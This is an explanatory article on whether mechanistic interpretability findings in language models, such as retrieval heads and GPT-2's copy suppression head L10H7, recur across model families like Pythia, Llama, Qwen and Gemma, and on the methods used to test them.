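# Do mechanisms found in one language model reappear in other model families?

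## What a mechanism claim is and what it means to replicate one

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain how a trained neural network computes its output by examining the parts inside it. The field mainly studies language models, which take a stretch of text and assign a probability to every possible next piece of text. Training improves these predictions by adjusting the model's weights, which are millions or billions of numbers. No engineer writes down the procedure that the finished weights carry out. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares the researcher's task to recovering readable source code from a compiled program.

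Many of the mechanisms researchers have found come from a few small models. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) lists seven example circuits, which are sets of connected components that together produce one behaviour. Four of the seven come from GPT-2 Small, a model OpenAI released in 2019. If such findings hold in other models, researchers can apply them to large models that nobody has examined; otherwise, they have to investigate each new model from the start.

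### Inside a transformer

The models in this literature are transformers, which process text as tokens. A tokenizer splits the text into these units, which may be whole words, fragments or single characters, all from a fixed vocabulary. Most vocabularies come from byte pair encoding (BPE), which starts with single characters and repeatedly adds the most frequent adjacent pair in a sample of text as a new unit, until the vocabulary reaches a set size. The vocabulary therefore depends on the sample, and which numbers get their own token is haphazard. *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) points out that in GPT-3's vocabulary, 710 may have a token of its own while 711 has none.

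The model turns each token into a vector, and every layer adds something to it. If hₗ is the vector at one position after layer l, then

hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + fₗ

where aₗ is the output of the layer's attention heads and fₗ the output of its MLP. This running sum is the residual stream. Later layers read from it whatever earlier layers put there, and a layer can erase something only by adding its negative.

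Each layer has several attention heads, which work in parallel to move information between positions. Elhage and colleagues showed that a head's weights can be separated into two parts. The query-key part compares the vector at the current position with the vector at each earlier one to produce the attention pattern, which is how much the head draws on each position. The output-value part determines what the head writes when it draws on a position. The head adds Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_O W_V xⱼ to position i, where xⱼ is the vector at position j and Aᵢⱼ is the share of attention that position i gives to position j. The query and key matrices affect this sum only through A. An attention pattern therefore shows where a head draws from but not what it writes.

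The MLP (multilayer perceptron, also called the "feed-forward layer") processes each position separately, applying a matrix multiplication, a non-linear function, and a second matrix multiplication. Rai and colleagues credit MLPs with storing and recalling facts and with arithmetic. After the last layer, the output layer multiplies the final vector by another matrix to give every token in the vocabulary a score, called its logit. A softmax function converts the logits into probabilities.

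### A mechanism claim and the evidence for it

A mechanism claim is a claim that specific components or representations in a model produce a behaviour through specific steps. One of the earliest, which Rai and colleagues use as a worked example, concerns how GPT-2 Small continues "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour to 26 attention heads and described what each contributes. For instance, head 9 of layer 9 is a "name mover", which attends to the name that should come next and copies it to the output.

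Three kinds of evidence support this last step. The researchers found through interventions that the head was important. The head also attended strongly to "Mary", and its attention to "Mary" correlated with the logit for "Mary" (above 0.81). Finally, when the researchers passed a name's vector through a name mover's output-value weights and read off the favoured tokens, the same name was among the top five more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

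Ablation is the simplest intervention. The researcher replaces a component's output with zero or an average and measures how much the behaviour degrades. The component may never output zero in ordinary use, so the damage could come from giving later layers unusual input. Using an average helps, but not always. If a component's activations are spread evenly around a circle, for example, their average is at the centre, where there are no real activations.

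Activation patching replaces an activation with one from another input. In an example from *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), the researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations. The researcher then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" and overwrites one component's activation with the saved one. If the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that component carries information about the landmark. Both prompts are in English and ask for a location, so patching components that register only those facts has no effect. Patching from "Il Colosseo è dentro" would instead locate where the model represents the prompt's language.

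The direction in which activations are copied determines what a patching experiment tests. Copying them from the run with the right answer into the other run tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying the other way tests whether it is necessary. If an output requires both components A and B, restoring A alone has no effect, but breaking A alone destroys the behaviour. If either component is enough, restoring A works, but breaking it has no effect. Transformers contain both arrangements, including backup heads that take over when another head fails. A second team that patches in the opposite direction can therefore miss a component that is present. Heimersheim and Nanda add that a patching result applies only to the kind of prompts used to obtain it.

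The logit lens applies the output layer to an activation from the middle of the model, without intervening on the model, and reads off the tokens that the activation favours. For a prompt that asks for the English translation of "nourriture", the lens can show "food" rising in rank through the layers. As Rai and colleagues note, it would probably miss any record that the word is French, since that record is not a candidate for the next token. The lens also works better on some models than on others. In BLOOM, a multilingual model, the top token in more than half of the early layers is often the input token, probably because those layers use a different coding from the last one, which the output layer cannot decode. If the lens shows nothing useful in a new model family, that is therefore weak evidence that the mechanism is missing there.

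### What could be the same in two models

Researchers can't find a GPT-2 mechanism in another model by its address, such as "head 7 of layer 10", because models differ in how many layers and heads they have. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers of 12 heads. Pythia-70M has six layers (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023, *Pythia*), so it has no layer 10. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the largest Llama 3 model has 126 layers of 128 heads, so its layer 10 is close to the input, while GPT-2 Small's is close to the output.

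Models of identical shape have the same problem. A layer adds up the outputs of its heads, and the order of the terms doesn't affect the sum, so swapping heads 3 and 7 along with their weights doesn't change what the model computes. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, concludes that there is no intrinsic reason to expect a function to appear under the same head number in two models, even if they have the same architecture and training corpus.

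Vectors, like head numbers, don't carry over from one model to another. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. The numbers that make up a direction for some property in Llama therefore have no meaning in Pythia. A researcher has to find the Pythia direction separately, by its function in that model.

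A component can therefore recur in another model only under a description that omits its exact location. Trott distinguishes five ways components of two models may correspond. Functional correspondence requires only that both models contain components that do the same job, such as heads that copy a name, wherever they sit. Positional correspondence means the components sit in a similar place, either in absolute terms or as a share of the model's depth. For example, copying heads might lie about halfway up in every model tested. Developmental correspondence means the components emerge at a similar point in training, for instance after each model has processed about 2 billion tokens. Relational correspondence means the components connect to other components in a similar way. Induction heads, the best-known recurring component, continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, and they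 depend on another head that records which token came before which. A researcher would look for that pairing in a new model. Configurational correspondence is geometric, as when heads with the same function occupy the same region of weight space in several models.

Trott treats shared function as the minimum and the only strictly necessary condition, with agreement on the other points as added support. The ranking is sensible, but the minimum is low. As he concedes, different systems often do the same job in different ways, and a mechanism claim is about how the job is done. Two models may both have heads that copy names and still differ in how the right name reaches those heads. Function is also hard to establish, because an attention pattern shows only what a head attends to. In Trott's own experiment, Pythia models with different starting weights were more alike in when certain heads formed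 than in where, but he notes that he did not test the heads' effect on predictions.

### The model families

Six developers supply most of the open models in this literature. When researchers repeat an experiment across these models, the differences most likely to matter are how the models treat digits and how their training data is documented.

Singh and Strouse compared tokenizers and found no agreed practice for numbers. They class GPT-3 as plain BPE, and GPT-2 belongs in the same class because the two vocabularies differ only in 24 extra tokens made of spaces, according to *Data Mixture Inference* (2024). Gemma 2 (*Modular Arithmetic*, 2025) and Qwen (*Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models*, 2026) split numbers into single digits. The first two generations of Llama also had one token per digit, but Llama 3 has a token for every number of up to three digits,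 because 100,000 of its 128,000 tokens come from tiktoken, OpenAI's tokenizer. *Debugging with Open-Source Large Language Models* (2024) gives the Llama 3 corpus as more than 15 trillion tokens from publicly available sources.

| Family | Developer | Year | Digits | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | OpenAI | 2019 | Plain BPE; some longer numbers have a token, others do not | Web pages linked from Reddit; text not released |
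| Pythia | EleutherAI | 2023 | BPE learned from the training corpus | The Pile, a public corpus, in a known order |
| Llama 1 and 2 | Meta | 2023 | One token per digit | Llama 1: shares by source, 67% of it Common Crawl; text not released |
| Llama 3 | Meta | 2024 | One token for each number of up to three digits | Size and general sources; text not released |
| Gemma 2 | Google | 2024 | One token per digit | Broad categories; text not released |
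| Qwen | Alibaba | from 2023 | One token per digit | Size and broad categories; text not released |
| Mistral 7B | Mistral AI | 2023 | One token per digit | Composition not published |

Pythia is the only model family in the table whose training text researchers can examine if they suspect that some of it produced a mechanism. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, built Pythia for research. Biderman and colleagues released 154 snapshots of each model taken during training, along with tools that reconstruct exactly which text the model had processed at each point.

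The digit column matters because tokenization affects where a researcher can intervene. The number 147 is one token in Llama 3 and three in Gemma 2, so a researcher who wants to overwrite "the activation at the number" has one position to overwrite in Llama 3 but must choose among three in Gemma 2. Tokenization also affects how well a model does the task. Singh and Strouse gave GPT-3.5 addition problems with numbers of seven to nine digits, which its tokenizer splits into groups of three from the left. Accuracy rose from 75.6% to 97.8% when they added commas to the numbers, which forced the groups to start from the right. Other separators worked about as well as commas, which suggests that the grouping caused the difference.

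### Three ways to repeat a finding

"Replication" can mean running the original procedure on a new model. *Modular Arithmetic* does this within a single study by looking for digit-by-digit processing in two sizes of Llama 3, in OLMo 2 7B from the Allen Institute for AI, and in Gemma 2 9B. Results from an unchanged procedure are easy to compare, but any flaw in the procedure can affect the new results too. If the first team misjudged what a head does because they relied on attention scores, the second team can make the same mistake.

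Testing the same claim with a different method guards against that. Researchers did this for the name-mover head in GPT-2 Small by examining first its attention pattern and then its weights. Agreement between the two methods strengthens the claim about GPT-2 Small but is not evidence about Llama.

Researchers also repeat findings within one family, across model sizes, random seeds (which set the starting weights), or fine-tuned versions (which developers make by training a finished model further). For example, *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), a study of how attention heads help resolve ambiguous words, repeats its experiments on other seeds of Pythia-14M and its full analysis on Pythia-410M, and leaves other families to future work. The larger model has nearly thirty times as many parameters, so the comparison does test scale, but both models learned from the same corpus. Fine-tuned versions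 provide even weaker evidence because they start from the original model's weights, so finding the same heads in both mainly shows that fine-tuning left them in place.

A replication counts as cross-family only if it tests another developer's model, whether it uses the original procedure or a new one. Moving from Llama 2 to Llama 3 does not qualify, because Meta made both models and kept nearly the same architecture, though it changed the data and the tokenizer.

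### What recurrence could be evidence for

Rai and colleagues call the evidence on whether circuits recur across models mixed. Several kinds of attention head have turned up in multiple models, but two networks trained on the same arithmetic task from different starting weights developed qualitatively different circuits. Only 1–5% of individual neurons recurred across GPT-2 models trained from different seeds. The question of whether a mechanism "replicates" therefore needs to be divided into which parts of the claim recur (the function, the place in the network, the order of steps, the geometry) and what their recurrence is evidence for.

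Trott describes a model as the product of an architecture, a set of initial weights and a body of training data. Models from different developers start from different weights, but nearly all are transformers of similar design, and their training text may overlap. A mechanism that appears in both Llama and Pythia might be there because predicting text has few good solutions, but it could just as well result from the similar design or any overlap in training text. A loose enough procedure will also find attention heads that fit its description in almost any transformer, including ones where those heads contribute nothing to the behaviour the mechanism is meant to explain.

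## Scoring every attention head to find retrieval heads

Attention patterns are the easiest evidence to collect for a claim about a mechanism, because a researcher can record every head's pattern while the model runs and apply one rule to all of them. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) did this for eleven models from four developers. They concluded that any model able to find a fact in a long text has a small set of retrieval heads, which attend to the relevant passage and copy tokens from it into the output.

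### The retrieval score

The score comes from the needle-in-a-haystack test. The researcher hides a sentence (the needle) in a long, unrelated text (the haystack), then asks a question that only the needle answers. One needle was the claim that eating a sandwich in Dolores Park is the best thing to do in San Francisco. Wu and colleagues checked that the models could not answer from memory, so a correct answer had to come from the text.

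As the model writes its answer, a head gets credit for a token under two conditions. The token must belong to the needle, and the input token that receives the most attention from the head must be that same token, at its place in the needle. If k is the set of tokens in the needle and g_h the set of tokens for which head h gets credit, then

retrieval score of h = |g_h ∩ k| / |k|

If the needle has ten tokens and a head gets credit for four of them, the head scores 4/10 = 0.4 on that test. Wu and colleagues ran about 600 tests on each model, combining three needles with 20 text lengths (1,000 to 50,000 tokens) and ten positions for the needle, and averaged each head's scores. A head that scores 0.4 on 300 tests and zero on the other 300 has a final score of (300 × 0.4) / 600 = 0.2, which is above the 0.1 threshold for a retrieval head.

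A head that gets credit for two tokens on every test also scores 0.2, although it behaves quite differently. Wu and colleagues therefore also recorded the share of tests on which a head copies at least one token, which is 0.5 for the first head and 1 for the second. Twelve heads reached 1 in a long-context version of Llama-2-7B, and 36 did in a long-context version of 01.AI's Yi-6B. The other retrieval heads copy only in some contexts or copy only some of the words. According to *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026), a head's score changes even from one generated token to the next, and many heads outside the top 20 are active at some point in an answer.

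In the four families that Wu and colleagues tested (Llama 2, Mistral, Yi and Qwen1.5), 45–73% of heads scored zero, 25–52% scored between zero and 0.1, and only about 3–6% scored above 0.1. The similar shares are part of the case that retrieval heads are universal, but those shares depend on an arbitrary threshold. Wu and colleagues use 0.1 in their method and 0.5 in a figure caption. *Interpreting and Mitigating Unwanted Uncertainty in LLMs* (2025) uses 0.5 for Llama-3.1-8B, and *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) treats the threshold as a setting to tune.

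A head can only get credit when the model writes tokens from the needle, so a model that fails the test will have low scores for every head and can't count as a counterexample to the universality claim.

### Masking the heads

A high score shows that a head attends to the right token at the right moment. To test whether the model depends on these heads, Wu and colleagues masked the highest-scoring ones and, for comparison, the same number of random heads. Masking the top 50 (about 5% of all heads) brought every model's result on the needle test below 50, while masking random heads reduced it much less.

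With only the strongest retrieval heads masked, the models tended to give part of the answer, such as the sandwich without the park, because weaker heads still copied some of the needle. With more heads masked, the models made up fluent but false answers. In these cases the remaining retrieval heads mostly attended to the first token of the input, where attention often goes when no token is relevant.

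For more realistic tasks, the team used only Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. They had GPT-4 write questions about recent news articles so that the model could not already know the answers. Masking retrieval heads cut the F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, by 9.2% and 23.1%, while masking random heads had no significant effect. On three benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, masking either kind of head made little difference when the model answered directly, but masking retrieval heads hurt it considerably when it wrote out its reasoning first (chain-of-thought). In the errors Wu and colleagues inspected, the model had missed information in the question, which suggests that it uses these heads to refer back to the problem as it reasons.

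### Inherited heads and recurring heads

Seven of the eleven models are variants of the other four, and most of these variants started from the base model's weights. Llama-2-7B-80K is Llama-2-7B after further pretraining on longer texts. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Qwen1.5-14B-Chat are base models fine-tuned to follow instructions. Mixtral-8x7B has several MLPs in each layer and uses only some of them for each token. Wu and colleagues presume that Mistral AI built it by copying the weights of Mistral 7B.

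The scores of base models and their variants had a correlation above 0.8, so the same heads do the copying before and after the additional training. A researcher who has found the retrieval heads in a base model can therefore expect to find them in its chat version. But the variants inherit these heads from the base model, so the correlation doesn't show whether a model trained from scratch would develop retrieval heads.

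Between families, the correlation was below 0.1, which Wu and colleagues attribute to different pretraining recipes. The correlation can't support that explanation because it compares heads at the same position in each model, and those positions are arbitrary. Two models trained on an identical recipe from different starting weights could also have a correlation near zero. Both families could therefore have retrieval heads despite the low correlation. A high correlation is a sign of shared weights, so Mixtral's similarity to Mistral 7B is good evidence that one came from the other, as is presumed.

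The evidence for recurrence is that each family has some high-scoring heads and fails the needle test without them. The eleven models provide this evidence from about six separate pretraining runs, counting Llama-2-13B and Yi-34B separately because they were not derived from the smaller models in their families.

### Newer families and other languages

Later work has found retrieval heads in families that Wu and colleagues did not test. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (Bayram, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, tested four models of similar size on identical samples. The needle was a passphrase of five random characters, which no model could have seen in training. Bayram used a simpler score, which measures how often a head's most-attended token lies anywhere in the needle when the model is about to answer. At a threshold of 0.1, 4.1% of heads qualified in Llama-2-7B,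 4.6% in Llama-3.1-8B, 7.5% in Qwen2.5-7B and 8.5% in OLMo-2-7B. Masking OLMo-2's 87 retrieval heads reduced accuracy from 1.00 to 0.00, while masking 87 random heads changed nothing. Qwen2.5 showed the same contrast.

In *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models*, Patel, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) repeated the original procedure in English, German, Chinese, Swahili and Afrikaans. They translated the needles and hid them in Wikipedia text in the same language. Of the heads that qualified as retrieval heads in at least one language, 57.6% qualified in all five in Qwen2.5-7B, 45.9% in Llama-3.1-8B and 41.5% in Microsoft's Phi-3.5. Much of the copying therefore does not depend on the language, although each model also has heads that qualify in only one. Patel and colleagues suggest that training on more non-English text leads to more shared heads, but three models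 that differ in many other ways are weak evidence for that.

Patel and colleagues' counts are not comparable with the earlier ones because their threshold is lower. They set it at 0.01, citing Wu and colleagues, who state a threshold of 0.1. As a result, 18–26% of all heads qualify in at least one language.

Their masking results also complicate the chain-of-thought finding. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 60.7% on maths word problems in four languages with no heads masked. The table shows how many percentage points it lost when heads were masked.

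| Heads masked | Random heads | Top retrieval heads |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 6.5 | 2.0 |
| 25 | 8.7 | 21.8 |
| 50 | 18.7 | 47.6 |

Masking 15 random heads hurt the model more than masking 15 retrieval heads. Most of the damage from random masking was in Swahili, where the model lost 19.6 points. When enough heads are masked, the retrieval heads do matter more, as in the original result, but by then random masking also does harm. A replication that reports only one number of masked heads, or only English, could miss both findings.

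### Other scoring rules select different heads

Wu and colleagues' rule gives high scores to heads that copy text verbatim, but many questions have answers that the text words differently. Several teams have therefore changed the rule, and their lists of heads overlap only partly.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, score a head without using the answer. They take its attention from the question to the relevant passage, summed over the passage and averaged over the tokens of the question. In Llama-3.1-8B, only 8 of the top 32 heads under this rule were also in the top 32 under the original one. Chance would give about one, since the model has 1,024 heads, so the two rules detect something in common. Sampling noise can't explain the remaining disagreement, because when Zhang and colleagues applied their rule to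 separate sets of questions, at least 50 of the top 64 heads stayed the same, compared with 32 of 64 between the two rules.

Masking heads from the new list also lowered performance more on the needle test, the test used for the older list. Llama-3.1-8B failed almost completely when the new list's top 32 heads were masked, while masking the top 32 original retrieval heads caused a much smaller decline. In Qwen2.5-7B, the difference was clear with 16 heads masked but smaller with 32.

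Patel and colleagues also changed the scoring rule. They put the needle in one language, asked for the answer in another, and gave a head credit for attending to the word whose translation the model was writing. In Qwen2.5-7B, only 2 of the top 15 heads for English output were also among the top 15 English retrieval heads. These "retrieval-transition heads" were mainly in the middle layers, whereas many of the ordinary retrieval heads were in the last three. Masking 25 retrieval-transition heads lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on the maths problems by 54 points. Some of that loss may have little to do with retrieval, because Qwen2.5-7B often produced repetitive or meaningless text when these heads were masked.

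*Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking* (2025) selects heads that help rank search results. Its top eight heads included none of the needle test's top eight in Llama-3.1-8B and two of them in Mistral-7B.

Xiao, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *DuoAttention*, don't score attention patterns at all. They define a retrieval head as one that significantly changes the model's output when it can attend only to the first few tokens and the most recent ones. To find such heads, they mix each head's normal output with its restricted output:

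output = α × full attention + (1 − α) × restricted attention

They then train only the α values, keeping the model's final activations close to the originals while a penalty pushes each α towards zero. Heads that keep a high α need the whole text. Long-context versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B performed about as well as before on the needle test when 25% and 50% of their heads, respectively, kept full attention.

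Those shares measure something different from the 5% figure, which is far smaller. Xiao and colleagues chose them to save memory without losing accuracy, not by counting heads above a natural cut-off. In Llama 3, several attention heads also share one set of keys and values, so the method has to keep or restrict the whole group, and it keeps the group if even one head is essential.

### What the heads write and what feeds them

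Most of these rules score a head only by where it attends, not by what it writes. The two usually match when the answer is a word in the needle. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) studies questions where they can differ. In its example, a text places a character called Yuki near the Eiffel Tower, and the answer to the question is "Yuki". A head may attend to "Eiffel Tower" and write a vector that favours "Yuki", but the original rule would not count this towards the head's score.

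They score what a head writes instead. For each position j in the text, they calculate

φⱼ = αⱼ × (u · W_O vⱼ)

where αⱼ is the head's attention to position j, W_O vⱼ is the vector it would write from there, and u is the output layer's direction for the correct answer. A head's score is its total φ from the needle minus its total from an equal length of other text. In Qwen3-8B, masking the top 50 heads under this rule reduced the quality of answers from 0.401 to 0.000 on a scale of word overlap. The top 50 under the original rule left it at 0.292. Recall of facts from memory and simple arithmetic stayed intact.

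The new rule did well in all six models tested, which came from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and OLMo 3.1 families. In the largest Gemma model, though, a version that used attention alone found more damaging heads. Gema and colleagues also ranked heads by activation patching in two models, and only two or three of the top ten were also on their own list. They conclude that the heads on their list matter as a group, and that no single one need be essential.

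The rules also score attention at different moments. Zhang and colleagues score it while the model reads the question, Bayram just before the answer, and Wu and colleagues while the model writes. When Bayram added a score for attention during writing, 22% of the heads on either list for Qwen2.5 appeared on both, compared with 47% for OLMo-2. Possibly, some heads locate the passage and others copy it. Induction heads may be enough for the copying. Once the model has written the first words of the needle, an induction head would attend to the next word and earn a high retrieval score without using the question.

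Head scores cannot show whether retrieval heads work the same way in two model families, because they don't measure what a head receives from earlier layers. Those inputs could differ even when the heads score equally high. Masking a head shows that the model needs it, but not how the head finds its target. Zhang and colleagues leave the circuit behind the heads they study to future work.

Bayram's experiments examine the queries and keys that produce the attention pattern. All of his models encode position by rotating pairs of dimensions in these vectors, and some pairs rotate more slowly from one token to the next than others. When he set 32 slowly rotating dimensions out of 128 to zero in the retrieval heads, accuracy fell from 1.00 to 0.18, compared with 0.98 when he set 32 random dimensions to zero. The effect had the same direction in OLMo-2, Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and Mistral. The size of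 the query weights was less consistent across models. Retrieval heads had smaller query weights than other heads in Qwen2.5 and larger ones in OLMo-2, with no reliable difference in either Llama model.

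## Reading the weights to identify copy suppression heads

A head's weights determine what it writes and how it finds its target, and a researcher can examine them without running the model on any text. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) examined the weights of head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small (L10H7). They concluded that the head's main job across all kinds of text is what they call copy suppression, which means lowering the probability of a token that earlier layers predict and that has already appeared in the text.

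### One sentence, step by step

The phrase "All's fair in love and" should continue with "war". By layer 10, however, the residual stream at "and" contains a vector that favours "love" as the next word. Repetition is often a sensible guess, because many words become more likely in a text once they have appeared. L10H7 builds its query from the residual stream and attends to the earlier token "love", which matches the query best. The head then writes a vector that lowers the logit of "love", leaving "war" as the top prediction. With L10H7 ablated, the model wrongly predicts "love and love", as McDougall, Conmy and Rushing report in a blog post.

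Earlier researchers had noticed that L10H7 lowers the logit of "Mary", the correct answer in the prompt about Mary and John. The same steps explain this effect. The name movers copy "Mary" to the output, and because "Mary" appears earlier in the prompt, L10H7 suppresses it as it would any other copy. The suppression is too weak to change the model's answer.

McDougall and colleagues measured how often this happens in ordinary text using OpenWebText, a public recreation of GPT-2's training data. They sampled from the 5% of predictions that L10H7 affected most, which accounted for half of the head's benefit to the model. In 80% of the sample, a token from the text was among the model's top ten predictions before L10H7, among the two tokens the head attended to most, and among the ten tokens whose logits the head lowered most.

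### Two tests on the weights

The test of the output-value weights calculates what L10H7 would write if it attended to a single token:

W_U W_OV MLP₀(W_E)

Here W_E holds the input vectors of all tokens, MLP₀ is the first layer's MLP, W_OV is the head's output-value matrix and W_U is the output layer. The product is a square table with a row and a column for each of GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens. The column for "love" lists how much attending to "love" would add to each token's logit. If the head suppresses copies, that column's entry for "love" should be strongly negative.

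For 84.7% of tokens, the token's own entry was among the ten most negative in its column. By chance, that would happen for about one token in 5,000. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of" and "their". In 78% of the cases on real text where L10H7 gave a token more than 10% of its attention, that token was among the ten it suppressed most.

The test of the query-key weights uses a similar table:

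W_U W_QK MLP₀(W_E)

This time the query comes from W_U. The output-layer vector for "love" stands in for a prediction of "love", and the row shows how strongly that prediction would make the head attend to each possible earlier token. For 95.7% of tokens, the strongest match was the token itself.

GPT-2 uses the same matrix for its input and output vectors, so a head that looks for earlier copies of the current token might also pass this test. McDougall and colleagues checked by replacing the predicted token's vector with the vector the model uses for a token it has just read. The match became much weaker, so L10H7 does respond to predictions.

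Both tests give the head cleaner inputs than it receives in use. In the cases where L10H7 mattered most, its attention to its two main targets averaged 0.21. Keeping only the part of each key that the stand-in vectors capture typically lowered that attention by 0.09, so the real keys evidently contain something else that the head uses.

### What the 76.9% measures

McDougall and colleagues then removed everything L10H7 does except copy suppression. From each earlier token, they kept only the part of the head's output that lowers that same token's logit. They also kept output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly at that point, and replaced the rest with averages. They measured the result as

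share explained = 1 − D_kept / D_removed

where D is the KL divergence from the intact model's predictions, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. D_removed is the divergence when an average replaces the head's whole direct effect on the output, and D_kept is the divergence when only copy suppression remains. If these were 0.100 and 0.023, for example, copy suppression would explain 77% of the head's effect. The actual figure, averaged over OpenWebText, was 76.9%.

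This figure is a share of one head's direct effect on the model's probabilities, helpful or harmful, not the share of predictions in which the head suppresses a copy. Copy suppression accounts for 82% of the head's net effect on the model's loss (its prediction error), but only 45% if increases and decreases in loss are not allowed to cancel out.

The figure is also weak evidence about how L10H7 chooses its targets, because the ablation keeps the head's real attention weights for the tokens it leaves in place. In a stricter version, McDougall and colleagues recalculated the attention using only the predicted tokens' output vectors, and the share explained fell to 25%. It rose to 61% when they included related words, such as "prison" for "prisons", and fitted a correction for each token in the vocabulary. They acknowledge that they can't say exactly when the head will suppress a copy, or how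 strongly.

Anyone repeating the ablation in another model would need a baseline. In GPT-2 Small, L10H7 had the highest score overall, but the ablation's two parts also recovered more than 50% of the effect for many other heads in the last three layers. A score of 60% in Llama would therefore not be enough to identify a copy suppression head.

### Heads in other models

McDougall and colleagues repeated the query-key test on every head of GPT-2 Medium. The two heads that stood out were among the three that most strongly suppressed the correct name in prompts like the one about Mary and John. This is good evidence that the test picks out the right heads, but GPT-2 Medium is in the same family as the model they first tested.

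For Pythia, McDougall and colleagues report only how heads behave. They scored each head on how much it suppresses the copied name and how much it suppresses the next token in a repeated sequence of random tokens. Across several architectures, heads that scored above zero on both measures tended to score high on both, so the suppression is not specific to names. Some Pythia heads suppress copies, but more weakly than L10H7. The strongest copy-suppressing heads were in GPT-2 Small and in Stanford's retrained versions of GPT-2, which share its architecture. The researchers say they have no mechanistic understanding of copy suppression in the larger models.

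Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, later used a different criterion to find suppressing heads in three fully trained Pythia models. They ablated each head on the same kind of name prompts and selected the one whose removal most reduced the model's preference for the correct name over the repeated one, measured as the difference between the two logits.

| Pythia model | Head | Attention to second mention of repeated name | Direct push on that name's logit | Loss of preference when ablated |
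|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | L8H9 | 0.934 | −6.22 | 2.66 |
| 410M | L12H12 | 0.336 | −2.10 | 1.76 |
| 1B | L11H0 | 0.527 | −7.27 | 1.59 |

The Pythia heads that Dahiya and Blondin selected make the wrong answer, "John", less likely, whereas L10H7 makes the correct answer, "Mary", less likely. The criterion selects heads that help with the task, so it would exclude a head like L10H7, whose removal makes the correct name more likely. Pythia's closest counterpart to L10H7 may therefore be a head that they did not select.

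Dahiya and Blondin's training snapshots fit McDougall and colleagues' suggestion that suppression might develop to correct earlier naive copying. Early in training, Pythia models favour the repeated name, which Dahiya and Blondin traced partly to heads that copy it. At this stage, the future suppressing head in the 160M model gives the name's second mention less than 1% of its attention. When they put the head's fully trained weights into the early model, the model's preference shifted from −0.753 (favouring the repeated name) to +0.849 (favouring the correct one). The experiment doesn't show whether the head responds to the copied prediction, as L10H7 does, or just to a name occurring twice.

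There is less evidence from other families. In two of Stanford's GPT-2 models, Dahiya and Blondin also found heads that support the correct preference late in training, but the heads differed between the models. In OLMo-1B, they replaced the whole activation at the repeated name, which doesn't identify any head. As of October 2026, no one appears to have published results from running the two weight tests on Llama, Gemma or Qwen.

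Even a head that passes both tests might be part of a different circuit. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes small models in which one head copies a token and another suppresses it, with attention patterns much like those in GPT-2. But the two heads work in parallel, so the first head's prediction can't affect where the second attends.

Other studies find suppression without tracing it to a head like L10H7. In *Tracing Facts or Just Copies?*, Campregher and colleagues studied prompts that contradict a fact the model has learned. Some heads favour the true answer, apparently by suppressing copying from the prompt in general, since strengthening them can also inhibit correct facts. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) studied questions with several answers, where the model must avoid repeating those it has already given. It found that most heads contribute moderately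 to both promoting and suppressing tokens. If suppression is spread across many heads, a search for one outstanding head could find nothing even in a model that suppresses copies.

### Obstacles to repeating the weight tests

GPT-2 is unusually convenient for these tests, partly because it uses the same matrix for input and output vectors. Pythia uses separate matrices, which removes the risk of mistaking a match between similar vectors for a response to predictions. But the researcher still has to choose a vector to represent each token the model has read. McDougall and colleagues chose the first MLP's output because GPT-2 Small predicted text slightly better when they deleted the original input vectors after that point (a loss of 3.044 rather than 3.047). That choice may be wrong for another model, and a poor choice would make a real copy suppression head look weak.

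Position is a bigger problem for the query-key test. GPT-2 adds position information to the input vectors, so the same matrix W_QK applies at every distance. The Llama, Qwen and Gemma models that Bayram examined rotate the queries and keys instead, which makes the score between positions i and j

xᵢᵀ W_Qᵀ R(j − i) W_K xⱼ

where the rotation R depends on the distance between the tokens. There is then a separate table for each distance. A head might match "love" with "love" from two tokens away but not from 2,000, so a researcher who tests one distance could miss it.

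Grouped-query attention, used in models such as Llama 3, causes less trouble. Heads in a group share key and value weights, but each head has its own query and output weights, so a researcher can still build both tables in the same way. However, the results for heads in the same group are no longer independent.

Normalisation rescales the residual stream before the heads read it, so a head's response to one component depends on the size of the others. McDougall and colleagues folded the learned part of this step into the weights and gave all their test vectors the same length. Some newer models also normalise the queries and keys, so multiplying the weight matrices no longer gives the attention scores. The researcher then has to normalise each token's query and key before ranking the matches.

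### Lowering confidence in the last layer

Another form of suppression has reappeared more consistently across model families. In *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024) gave models prompts such as "As we all know, the capital of France is" and used the logit lens to track the probability of "Paris" across layers. The probability fell in the last layer of Meta's OPT-1.3B and three sizes of GPT-2, and the last MLP also lowered it in Llama-2-7B. Lv and colleagues call this a universal anti-overconfidence mechanism, since training heavily penalizes confident wrong answers.

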